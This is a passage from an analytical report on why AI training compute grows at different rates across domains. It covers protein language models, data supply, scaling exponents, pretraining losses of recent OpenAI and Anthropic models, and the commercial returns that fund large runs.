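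The researchers first tested repetition by training models with 150 million and 3 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, or about 13 passes through a 15-billion-token version of UniRef50. Increasing the model size brought diminishing returns for the causal model. The larger masked model overfitted badly, and it overfitted with all three ways of repeating the data that they tried.

By Muennighoff's formula, 13 passes over the data should still help considerably, so masked protein models seem to tolerate less repetition than language models. This is surprising given the good results for diffusion models, which also learn by filling in hidden tokens. One possible reason is that Cheng and colleagues didn't use dropout, a common safeguard against overfitting. When they switched to a more varied dataset of 939 million sequences and 194 billion unique tokens, most of them metagenomic, the models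 did much better on proteins unlike those in training.

They then trained more than 300 models, from 3.5 million to 10.7 billion parameters, and looked for the best model size at seven compute budgets between 1e18 and 1e21 FLOP. With ten times the compute, a causal model should be about 4 times larger and be trained on about 3 times the data, close to the pattern for text. A masked model should be 6 times larger and be trained on only 1.7 times the data.

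For masked models, compute can therefore grow with roughly the fourth power of the data rather than the square. The table shows how much difference this makes when models train once on each of the 1.4 trillion tokens in all protein sequences known in early 2024.

| Rule | Data needed for 10x compute | Compute growth if data grow 20% a year | Compute that 1.4 trillion tokens support |
|---|---|---|---|
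| Text, 20 tokens per parameter | 3.2x | 1.44x | 5.9e23 FLOP |
| Causal protein models | 2.6x | 1.5x | 7.6e23 FLOP |
| Masked protein models | 1.7x | 2.2x | 2.5e25 FLOP |

The first two rules put the ceiling close to the largest protein runs, xTrimoPGLM-100B (6e23 FLOP) and ESM3 (1.1e24). But ESM3 is a masked model, and under the masked rule it could have used about 20 times more compute. That estimate is shaky because it extends a curve fitted on runs of up to 1e21 FLOP to 25,000 times that compute.

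Cheng and colleagues also checked their rules against two existing models, Meta's ESM-2 with 3 billion parameters and the causal model ProGen2-xlarge. Using the same compute as each, they trained a larger model on fewer tokens, and both new models did better across a range of tasks. Meta had trained the ESM-2 family on nearly a trillion tokens by repeating about 20 billion tokens 45 times. Text models stop gaining from repeated data before that point, and increasing ESM-2 from 3 billion to 15 billion parameters improved it only slightly. Meta could have used more data, since the metagenomic database BFD already held billions of sequences and the developers of ProtBERT-BFD had trained on it a year earlier.

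Spinner and colleagues tested the effect of new data more directly. They used 14 versions of AMPLIFY, a small protein model, each trained on the UniRef100 database as it stood in a different year from 2011 to 2024. They then correlated the models' scores for mutated proteins with laboratory measurements of how well those proteins worked, using 213 datasets. A perfect ranking would give a correlation of 1.

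More data did not reliably help. The average correlation fell between 2018 and 2021 even as the database grew, and it was only 0.38 in the best year. Laboratory labels made a much bigger difference. When the researchers fitted a simple regression on top of the model using 10% of the measurements in each dataset, the correlation rose to 0.52, and with 80% it reached about 0.675. Some of that gain may come from the same protein positions appearing in both the training and test data, which the researchers acknowledge.

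For one well-studied protein, the antibiotic-resistance enzyme β-lactamase, correlations did rise steadily, from about 0.25 to more than 0.6, as the sequence database grew. But a model also trained on a single laboratory dataset reached about 0.6 regardless of which year's sequences it started from, so one experiment helped about as much as a decade of new sequences.

Spinner and colleagues conclude that protein data has not reached saturation, because the results still change when the data change. This inference is weak because each year's model came from a single training run, so some of the changes could be chance, and because a small model may be unable to use data that would help a large one. The comparison with laboratory labels is more convincing because the difference is so large.

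### Did the newest biology models run out of data?

The leading biology models since 2022 have used data in very different ways. The compute figures below for ProGen3 and Evo 2 are estimates based on parameter and token counts.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens processed | Tokens per parameter | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 (2022) | 15 billion | Nearly 1 trillion | About 60 | 7.4e22 FLOP |
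| xTrimoPGLM-100B (2023) | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 10 | 6e23 FLOP |
| ESM C (2024) | 6 billion | 6.2 trillion | About 1,000 | 2.4e23 FLOP |
| ProGen3 (2025) | 46 billion, partly active | 1.5 trillion | 33 | About 1e23 FLOP |
| Evo 2 (2025) | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | About 230 | 2.2e24 FLOP |

If developers agreed on the best balance between model size and data, the fourth column would be fairly steady. Instead it varies a hundredfold.

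**ProGen3** comes from Profluent, a company that designs proteins. Profluent's *Introducing ProGen3* (2025) describes a training set of 3.4 billion full-length proteins with 1.1 trillion unique tokens. The largest model was trained on each token only 1.4 times on average. The usual estimate from total parameters and training tokens is 4.1e23 FLOP, but the model uses only some of its parameters on each token. Profluent reports a fourfold speed-up from this design, which suggests a figure nearer 1e23 FLOP.

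*Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* (Bhatnagar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger models generate more varied proteins. The 46-billion-parameter model generated 59% more distinct kinds of protein than the 3-billion one and nearly three times as many as the 339-million one. Laboratory tests confirmed that larger models can produce viable proteins from a wider range of families. Larger models also gained more from training on laboratory data, which raised the largest model's correlation with measured protein fitness from 33% to 67%.

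Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute, was trained on DNA. Under the text formula, its 9.3 trillion tokens would support 2.6e25 FLOP, about 12 times what Arc used. A shortage of raw sequence therefore can't have stopped Arc from training a larger model, though much of that DNA is probably repetitive.

The ESM models show how little recent progress has depended on larger training runs. In May 2026, Biohub (2026), a research organisation where the ESM team now works, released a structure predictor called ESMFold2 and an atlas of 6.8 billion protein sequences with 1.1 billion predicted structures. Both build on ESM C, a language model trained on about 2.8 billion sequences. The team had already unveiled ESM C in 2024, according to Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*, and the largest version of ESM C used only about a fifth as much compute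 as ESM3.

Much of ESM C's improvement over ESM-2 came from data. According to EvolutionaryScale's *ESM Cambrian*, the 600-million-parameter ESM C performs nearly as well as the 15-billion-parameter ESM-2, and it used less than a third of the compute. The new models also had some design improvements, but the biggest change was the training set, which included far more metagenomic sequences. If sequences averaged 200 to 300 amino acids, ESM C would have gone through its data about 7 to 11 times.

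EvolutionaryScale tested how well protein models identified amino acids that touch in the folded protein, and found no sign of diminishing returns up to 6 billion parameters. But Cai and colleagues report that larger protein models don't consistently predict the effects of mutations better, so whether more compute is worth buying depends on what the developer wants the model to do.

ESM C also gives reason to doubt the scaling rules above. For ESM C's training compute, Cheng and colleagues' rule for masked models gives a model of about 85 billion parameters and 480 billion tokens. EvolutionaryScale used one-fourteenth as many parameters and 13 times as many tokens. It may have wanted a model that needed less compute to run, but it describes only its two smaller models as trained past the compute-optimal point. If the best masked models really need this much data, the ceiling of 2.5e25 FLOP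 is far too high.

### Is biology short of data or of compute?

In February 2026, Epoch AI concluded from its new database of 1,196 biology models that progress seemed limited more by the availability and quality of data than by compute. It didn't test this conclusion with an experiment, but its figures on training data offer some support. Among models with a known training set, the most widely used source was the Protein Data Bank, which is also one of the slowest-growing sources.

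Profluent's founder, Ali Madani, takes the opposite view. In April 2025 he told Kahn (2025), in *Biotech startup Profluent says it has discovered AI ‘scaling laws’*, that protein developers were nowhere near using up their data. Profluent had access to 80 billion sequences from public and private sources and expected to double that soon. Upstarts Media later reported 115 billion unique sequences, or about 20 trillion tokens. This is about 14 times the public stock in early 2024 and more than Llama 3's training set.

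If all of those tokens were as useful as text, they would support a run of 1.2e26 FLOP, roughly a thousand times the compute used to train ProGen3. They may not be, because Profluent benefits from reporting a large number, outsiders can't inspect the private part of the data, and "unique" may only mean that no two sequences are identical. ProGen3's training set was also only about 4% the size of the collection Profluent had access to when it announced the model. Perhaps the rest was of lower quality, or perhaps Profluent couldn't afford to train on it. Epoch AI puts the cost of a 1e24 FLOP run in the high millions of dollars, so a 1.2e26 FLOP run would cost hundreds of millions, but Profluent had raised only $44 million by April 2025.

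The two views are compatible because they are mostly about different data. Raw sequences are plentiful enough for much larger runs, and developers outside biology can also use them. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, found evidence that Anthropic had included them in training its latest general models. Structures and laboratory measurements are scarce, and they matter most for many of the predictions biologists want to make. A developer who sees little improvement from extra sequences has little reason to buy the compute to process them.

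The supply of training data explains when growth slowed for protein language models better than it explains the growth rate afterwards. BFD's 2.5 billion sequences contain around 5e11 tokens, which would support about 7.5e22 FLOP by the text formula. ProtBERT-BFD had used half of that compute when growth slowed in May 2021. Compute then grew 3.7x a year, while 20% more data a year would support growth of only 1.44x under the text formula or 2.2x under the masked rule, though the uncertainty interval for the measured rate includes 2.2x. Developers must have been using sequences they had previously ignored, making more passes over the same data or accepting poorer returns.

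A data limit is even more plausible for specialised models such as AlphaFold, because they depend on structures determined by experiment. The supply of those structures supports compute growth of only 1.13x a year. Measured growth was 2.2x a year, but its uncertainty interval starts at 1.1x, so the measurement doesn't rule out that limit.

### Weather and robots

Weather models have the most rigid supply of training data. Most of them learn from ERA5, an hourly reconstruction of past global weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Huawei trained Pangu-Weather on 39 years of it, from 1979 to 2017, and made 100 passes through the data. Another year of weather adds 2.6% to a record of that length, which supports compute growth of about 1.05x per year.

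Listed training compute for weather models has not risen. Pangu-Weather used 4.0e22 FLOP in 2023, while FGN, a Google DeepMind model from 2025, used about a quarter as much, at 9.6e21. The lack of growth is consistent with a limit on training data, but this comparison covers only two models. A fixed historical weather record would by itself make compute level off rather than fall, so more efficient methods probably account for the drop. The record is also large, with about 24 trillion numbers at Pangu-Weather's resolution, although neighbouring places and hours are so similar that most of those numbers add little information.

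Robot data is scarce because someone has to produce it. A person may steer a robot arm through a task thousands of times, or a robot may practise while cameras record it. One of the largest collections described so far belongs to Generalist, a US start-up, which reported 270,000 hours of object handling in November 2025 and was adding 10,000 hours a week. Generalist found that its models improved according to a power law as the training data grew.

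At that pace the collection would nearly triple in a year, which would let compute grow more than eightfold under the square relation. The limit here is how much developers will pay for data, and that can change quickly. For now, much of the compute counted for robot models comes from training on language. OpenVLA, the largest robot model in Section 2's table, was trained on 970,000 recorded robot tasks, but about three-quarters of its 1.1e23 FLOP went into training Llama 2 7B, the language model inside it, on text.

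### How much text is left?

Language models may soon face a data limit too. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public text written by people was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate allows for low-quality text and repetition. Epoch AI expected language models to use up this stock sometime between 2026 and 2032.

At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens support a run of 2.7e28 FLOP. If the largest run is now around 4.5e27 FLOP, as the trend in Section 2 suggests, training compute can grow by a factor of six before reaching that limit, which would take little more than a year at the recent rate. The interval is wide enough that training runs could already have reached the limit or could be nearly three years away from it.

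Developers can work around a shortage of text by having one model rephrase web pages to train another, adding images and sound, or using more of their compute on problems whose answers software can check. Compute for language models may therefore keep growing after the text runs out, but the square relation between data and compute would then be little help in predicting how fast.

### Domains that had data to spare

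A limited supply of data explains well why training compute is limited in weather modeling and protein structure prediction, where the best data come from measurements that nobody can speed up much. It probably also contributed to the slowdown in compute growth for protein language models. It doesn't explain why language came to use so much more compute than every other domain.

Image recognition is the clearest counterexample to the idea that data supply sets the pace. Training compute for dedicated image recognition models stalled in 2023 while compute for language models kept growing, even though images were expected to last longer than text. In 2022, Epoch AI forecast that AI developers would use up high-quality text before 2026, but would not run out of images until between 2030 and 2060.

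The fall in training compute for games is even harder to explain by data supply, because self-play can generate as many new positions as a developer will pay for. Evo 2 had far more DNA data than its training compute required, and Meta trained ESM-2 on a small part of the protein data then available. In all these cases, developers could have found more data but chose not to use the compute to train on it, either because they expected too little improvement or because other uses of their chips looked more valuable.

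## Do some domains gain more from extra compute?

Developers with data to spare may still turn down a larger run if it would improve the model too little. The improvement depends on the scaling exponent, a, and small differences in it have large effects:

| Scaling exponent | Reducible error that 10x compute removes | Compute needed to halve the reducible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | 1,000,000x |
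| 0.10 | 21% | 1,000x |
| 0.15 | 29% | 100x |
| 0.30 | 50% | 10x |

Language has one of the lowest published scaling exponents and by far the largest training runs. This seems to be the reverse of what would happen if exponents drove growth, since developers would then put most of their compute into the domains with the highest exponents. Much of this mismatch comes from how researchers measure error.

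### What researchers have measured

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), an early study from the Chinese company Baidu, compared translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The researchers trained models on increasingly large slices of each dataset, starting at about 0.1%, and searched for the best model size for each slice. In every domain, the error fell as a power of the amount of data, with exponents usually between 0.07 and 0.35. Better model designs lowered the error but didn't change the exponent, so inventing better models may not make a domain's error fall faster as data grows.

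OpenAI ran a similar comparison three years later, this time measuring compute. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained transformers of nearly the same design to predict images, video, captioned pictures and mathematics problems, and took their language results from GPT-3. The best way to divide compute between model size and data was almost the same in every domain, but the exponent relating error to compute ranged from 0.048 to 0.19.

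The Chinchilla experiments imply a steeper figure for language. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fitted the loss as 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28 for N parameters and D tokens. With the best split of compute between the two, the reducible loss (the part above 1.69) falls with a compute exponent of 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models on text and images together and found an exponent of about 0.049 for the total loss, almost the same as GPT-3's.

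In *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2022), Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues trained image recognition models with up to 2 billion parameters on up to 3 billion images, then tested them on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs.

Board games have no loss to compare, so researchers measure playing strength. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used DeepMind's AlphaZero method to train agents on Hex, which gets harder as the board gets larger. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, used the same method on Connect Four and Pentago.

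| Domain | Source | What changes | With more of | Exponent | Range tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Hestness and colleagues | Share of tokens wrong | Data | 0.128 | Up to 130 million tokens per language |
| Language | Henighan and colleagues | Total loss | Compute | 0.048 | Up to GPT-3 |
| Language | Henighan and colleagues | Total loss | Parameters | 0.070 | Up to GPT-3 |
| Language | Hoffmann and colleagues | Reducible loss | Compute | 0.15 | Over 400 models, up to 16 billion parameters |
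| Text and images | Shukor and colleagues | Total loss | Compute | 0.049 | 457 models |
| Image generation | Henighan and colleagues | Reducible loss | Compute | 0.10 to 0.19 | About 100 million images |
| Video | Henighan and colleagues | Reducible loss | Compute | 0.14 | About 100 hours of video |
| Mathematics problems | Henighan and colleagues | Reducible loss | Compute | 0.17 | Computer-generated problems |
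| Image recognition | Zhai and colleagues | Reducible ImageNet error | Compute | About 0.35 | From under 1 to over 10,000 chip-core-days |
| Connect Four and Pentago | Neumann and Gros | Playing strength | Compute | About 0.55 | Small AlphaZero-style models |
| Hex | Jones | Playing strength | Compute | About 1.25 | Boards from 3×3 to 9×9 |

Exponents for data and compute aren't interchangeable. When compute rises with the square of the data, as in Section 3, an exponent of 0.128 for data corresponds to only about 0.064 for compute.

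Robotics has no equally clean figure for compute. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, found that robots' performance in unfamiliar settings improved roughly as a power law in the number of places and objects they had trained on, and that this variety mattered much more than the number of demonstrations. Sartor and Thompson (2025), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, pooled results from 327 papers and concluded that robot performance improves notably faster with added resources than language performance does. Their conclusion is suggestive at best, because the papers used different robots, tasks and measures of success.

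### Why a steeper exponent can be worth less

An exponent describes only the reducible error, which in some domains is a small part of the total. The table shows how much a tenfold increase in compute from one petaflop-day (8.6e19 FLOP) would reduce the error in each domain, based on the curves that Henighan and colleagues fitted.

| Data | Exponent | Irreducible loss | Reducible loss | 10x compute cuts reducible loss by | 10x compute cuts total loss by |
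|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8×8 pixels | 0.19 | 3.13 | 0.03 | 35% | 0.4% |
| Images, 16×16 pixels | 0.16 | 2.64 | 0.06 | 31% | 0.6% |
| Images, 32×32 pixels | 0.10 | 2.21 | 0.14 | 21% | 1.3% |
| Video | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 28% | 5% |
| Mathematics problems | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 32% | 17% |
| Language | 0.048 | Not estimated | 2.57 in total | – | 10% |

The smallest images have the least to gain from extra compute, despite having the steepest exponent, because models of that size already predict them almost perfectly. The first three rows use the same pictures at different resolutions, yet their exponents differ, so there is no single exponent for images or for vision as a whole.

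The language figure is low partly because it covers the total loss. Henighan and colleagues left out the floor for text because they couldn't estimate it, even with GPT-3's results. If a floor exists, the exponent for the total loss is roughly the exponent for the reducible loss multiplied by the reducible share. With the Chinchilla floor of 1.69, about 34% of a loss of 2.57 is reducible. Multiplying that share by a reducible-loss exponent of 0.15 gives about 0.05, close to the published 0.048. This check is rough because the two teams used different text and tokens, but it suggests that the scaling curve for language isn't unusually flat.

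The fitting method can change the exponent even within one task. Hestness and colleagues found exponents of 0.30 and 0.36 for two translation models of fixed size when they allowed for a floor. When they picked the best model size for each amount of data and left out the floor, the exponent was 0.128.

The exponent also depends on how error is measured. If a weather model's average error in degrees falls with an exponent of 0.1, its squared error falls with an exponent of 0.2, although the forecasts are the same. Exponents for playing strength are even less comparable with exponents for loss. In the two board-game studies, the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. With Jones's exponent, a tenfold increase in compute produces a program that beats its predecessor in about 95% of games, compared with 78% using Neumann and Gros's exponent. Neither win rate can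 be compared with an 11% fall in text loss.

A larger model can still learn something useful when the remaining loss is low. Henighan and colleagues retrained their image generators to classify ImageNet pictures and found that classification kept improving with model size even after the original loss had nearly levelled off. The last small reductions in loss may therefore bring some of the improvements that matter to people.

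On ImageNet, though, the error rate is already close to the lowest that extra compute could achieve. Zhai and colleagues' fit puts that minimum at about 9% of pictures, and their largest model got only 9.55% wrong. By that fit, even unlimited compute would remove only about half a percentage point, despite the steep exponent of 0.35. Some of the remaining errors come from ambiguous or mistaken labels, which a larger model can't fix. This limit explains the stall in dedicated image-recognition models better than a shortage of pictures does, although developers could still have scaled up for harder visual tasks.

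### Where language models stand

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its main models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques use abilities that come from training a predictor on a very large body of data, so developers should track that predictor's quality. OpenAI measured this quality on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

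The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss. Researchers calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, then averaging the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). OpenAI's figures, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761. The typical probability given to the correct token was about 37% for GPT-3.5 and is 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

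Nearly all the recent fall in loss came in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster.

GPT-3's scaling law, which has an exponent of 0.048, gives a rough estimate of the compute growth needed for each rate of improvement. Growth of 5.0x a year should have lowered GPT-4's loss by almost 0.07 in a year, but the loss fell by only 0.022, which corresponds to growth of 1.7x. Lowering the loss by 0.156 within a year from about 0.88, its level at the break, would take nearly 60 times as much compute. These figures could be well off because the law was fitted to web text instead of OpenAI's code, but it is very unlikely that the whole improvement came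 from larger runs of the old kind.

Better training methods could account for much of the rest. The AI start-up Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that its methods matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about one-fiftieth of the FLOP. At an exponent of 0.048, a 50-fold efficiency gain lowers loss by about 17%, the same reduction as from 50 times more compute.

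Another possibility is that OpenAI applied a backlog of ideas and unused compute within a few months, and that the new rate won't last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model from around the time of the break as the combined result of two years of research.

Anthropic's losses offer a partial check on OpenAI's. Kaplan published them in response, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 lists the values in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The two companies' losses are on different scales, so only the changes are comparable. Anthropic's loss stayed at 0.279 for three successive Claude Sonnet models from June 2024 to February 2025, then fell to 0.250 by April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased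 model in November. The 2026 acceleration therefore isn't peculiar to OpenAI's test. But like OpenAI's, Anthropic's losses were flat before they fell, so they don't rule out a backlog.

According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's measurements may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how the company divides text into tokens, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. The biggest gap for the present question, which Raschka noticed, is that OpenAI plotted loss against time rather than training FLOP. Without the compute figures, nobody outside the company can calculate an up-to-date exponent.

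机器之心 quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as writing that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 1e26 FLOP each, and often much less. By comparison, Grok 4 used 5.0e26 FLOP in 2025. So at least one leading developer has fallen far below the 4e27 to 5e27 FLOP that Section 2 projected for the largest runs, while lowering its models' loss faster than before.

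### When loss and usefulness come apart

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. The table combines OpenAI's losses with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
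|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts code better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a developer who judged the two by pretraining loss alone would have put more money into the lower-scoring model.

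Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured this effect in open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best open models (95% interval 35% to 75%). This suggests that roughly half of the progress in open models came from outside pretraining, though the leading closed models may differ.

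The loss of OpenAI's models has fallen much faster since February 2026, but their capability scores have not sped up to match. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models may differ in how well they use long outputs. If so, a model could become much better at predicting the next token without improving as much at long tasks.

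### How much compute is a lower loss worth?

Suppose a developer values each unit of loss at V dollars and pays p dollars per FLOP. The developer wants to keep the combined cost of the remaining error and the compute as low as possible. Leaving out the irreducible loss, which no spending can change, that cost is:

V·A·C^(-a) + p·C

The best point comes when one more FLOP costs exactly as much as the improvement it buys. Setting the derivative with respect to C to zero gives:

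p = V·A·a·C^(-a-1)

C* = (V·A·a/p)^(1/(1+a))

Multiplying the first of these equations by C shows that the compute bill equals the exponent a times the value of the remaining reducible error. A developer should therefore spend 5% of that value on compute in a domain with an exponent of 0.05, and 30% in a domain with an exponent of 0.3.

C* can grow only if V rises or p falls, because A and a stay fixed from year to year. It grows in proportion to (V/p)^(1/(1+a)). If V/p rises 4.2x a year, the recent growth rate of frontier compute, the best training run grows 3.9x a year with an exponent of 0.05 and 3.0x a year with an exponent of 0.3. The domain with the larger exponent grows more slowly because its developers remove the remaining error faster, which leaves less for additional compute to remove.

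To compare the two effects, suppose two domains have the same reducible error today, and each domain's current run costs 1% of what removing all of that error would be worth. The best run is 4.6 times the current size in the domain with an exponent of 0.05 and 13.7 times in the one with an exponent of 0.3. The domain with the higher exponent starts with runs three times as large, but the other overtakes it after about four years.

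These differences are too small to explain the growth rates in Section 2. If language has an exponent of 0.05 and its largest runs grow 5.0x a year, V/p must be rising about 5.4x a year. If V/p rose equally fast for specialised protein models, their measured growth of 2.2x a year would require an exponent of 1.14. Ten times the compute would then remove 93% of the reducible error, far more than on any error curve in the table of measured exponents. Protein language models, at 3.7x a year, would need an exponent of about 0.29. That is conceivable, but ESM-2 improved only slightly between 3 billion and 15 billion parameters, which doesn't suggest such a steep curve.

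Chips get cheaper for everyone at about the same rate, so most of the difference between domains must come from V, which depends largely on what customers will pay. But the cost of compute also includes what a company could have earned by using the same chips for something else. A company with a profitable language model therefore faces a higher p for a protein model, even if both would run in the same data center.

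In this model, better training methods reduce the best run size. If a new method makes each FLOP as effective as ten, the best run shrinks by 10% with an exponent of 0.05 and by 41% with an exponent of 0.3. This might help explain why a newer weather model used less compute than Pangu-Weather, but the effect is too weak at language's low exponent to explain why many Claude models used so little. According to 机器之心, Kaplan says that Anthropic still needs huge amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, so the final run competes with those uses.

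### Where the spending model fails

The derivation treats every unit of loss reduction as equally valuable, but value often increases in steps. A robot that drops one plate in ten is useless in a restaurant, but it might be useful if it dropped only one in ten thousand. Pachocki describes something similar in language models. According to overfeed.news, groundbreaking results in mathematics began at a loss of about 0.76, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

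Exponents matter much more when a product has to reach a threshold. Suppose a product becomes useful only when its reducible error falls by another 20%. That takes 2.1 times as much compute with an exponent of 0.3, but 87 times as much with an exponent of 0.05. A developer in the first domain might try it, but one in the second would need a very large budget or better methods, and might reasonably spend nothing until it had one or the other.

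The formula also goes wrong near an error floor. Under the formula, runs should keep growing as long as V/p keeps rising, however little error remains, but nobody pays for an improvement too small to notice. Similarly, Jones found that returns to compute in Hex were steep until the program played perfectly, and then stopped. Go and StarCraft II programs were still short of perfect play in 2019, but they could beat top human players, so further strength was worth little outside research.

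Finally, the developer needs to know A and a before choosing C*. In many domains nobody has measured them over a wide enough range to justify a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Is a predictable return better than a steep one?

A reliable scaling law lets developers predict how well a large run will perform before they pay for it. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the planned size. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. If the predicted loss had been too high, OpenAI could have changed the design or cancelled the project at little cost.

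The reliability of a scaling curve can outweigh a big difference in exponents. With an exponent of 0.05, a tenfold increase in compute reliably removes 11% of the reducible error. With an exponent of 0.3 it would remove 50%, but if there is only a one-in-five chance that the curve continues to the larger scale, the expected reduction is 10%. A cautious developer would choose the flatter, more reliable curve, particularly if one failed run could bankrupt the company.

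The timing gives this argument some support. OpenAI researchers published scaling laws for language in January 2020, a few months before GPT-3. Games had no comparable laws when DeepMind trained AlphaStar in 2019, and protein language models had none when their growth slowed in 2021. Neumann and Gros later calculated that the networks in well-known game-playing systems were much too small for the compute used. This result might have encouraged larger models, but developers had mostly moved on from games by then.

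Images are the main problem for this explanation. Hestness and colleagues had found power laws for image recognition by 2017, and Henighan and colleagues found very regular power laws for image generation in 2020. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) found them again with a different method, for both loss and the share of image tokens predicted wrongly. Yet the largest image and video run in Section 2 used about 1/300 as much compute as Grok 4. So predictability clearly isn't sufficient for very large runs, though it may be necessary.

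Language probably differed from other domains because a single loss curve tracked improvements in many products. Lower text loss tended to bring better translation, programming, summaries and answers, whereas lower image-generation loss mainly brought better images. A language developer could therefore justify a training run with returns from many markets, without knowing in advance which would be profitable.

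Even in language, developers can predict a model's loss much better than its abilities. A multiple-choice score, for example, depends on how much probability the model gives the right answer and on how it divides the rest among the wrong ones. When OpenAI released its figures, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a post that Don't Worry About the Vase quotes, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

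## Do commercial returns decide where the compute goes?

A company that can sell one language model to programmers, lawyers, call centres and students can justify a much larger training run than a company whose model only predicts protein structures. The spending model in Section 4 also suggested that domains differ mainly in how much a better model is worth. If commercial returns decide where the compute goes, the domains that earn the most should have the largest runs, and those runs should grow after the money arrives.

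### What the largest runs cost

Epoch AI converts training compute into dollars by working out how many chip-hours a run needs and multiplying by the hourly price:

cost = C / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Grok 4's 5.0e26 FLOP of training compute would cost between $420 million and $1.4 billion on Nvidia H800 chips. This estimate assumes a peak speed of 9.89e14 FLOP/s per chip, a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, and the 30–50% utilisation typical of large runs. The true figure could be higher, because reinforcement learning uses chips much less efficiently than pretraining does.

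One other model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, provides a check on this formula. Epoch AI estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic trained it with 3.6e25 FLOP, which would cost $30 million to $100 million by the formula. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the cost at "a few $10M's", so the formula seems about right, or a little high.

GPT-3 cost roughly $4.6 million to train in 2020, so the cost of the largest training run grew 2.4x to 3.0x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. The compute used in the largest run grew faster, at 4.2x a year, because computing became cheaper.

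Final training runs also account for less than half of developers' spending on research and development (R&D) compute. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which about 10% went to final runs of models it released. The share was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. At those ratios, a company planning a $500 million final run would need $2 billion to $5 billion for all its R&D compute.

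### Revenue has grown faster than the cost of a run

OpenAI and Anthropic can now raise such sums easily. Their combined annual run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). The whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year, and each of the other companies that mainly develop models was still below $1 billion at last report. The combined figure is slightly imprecise because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its share.

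Compute spending has risen quickly too. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI's spending has been growing 3x a year, and that its president, Greg Brockman, testified it would reach $50 billion in 2026. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The two companies with the most revenue from language models are therefore taking a growing share of the world's new AI chips.

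Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, so its finances are the best documented. The table combines press reports of its filings with Epoch AI's estimates for 2025. The first-quarter figures come from subtracting the second quarter from half-year totals or working back from reported growth.

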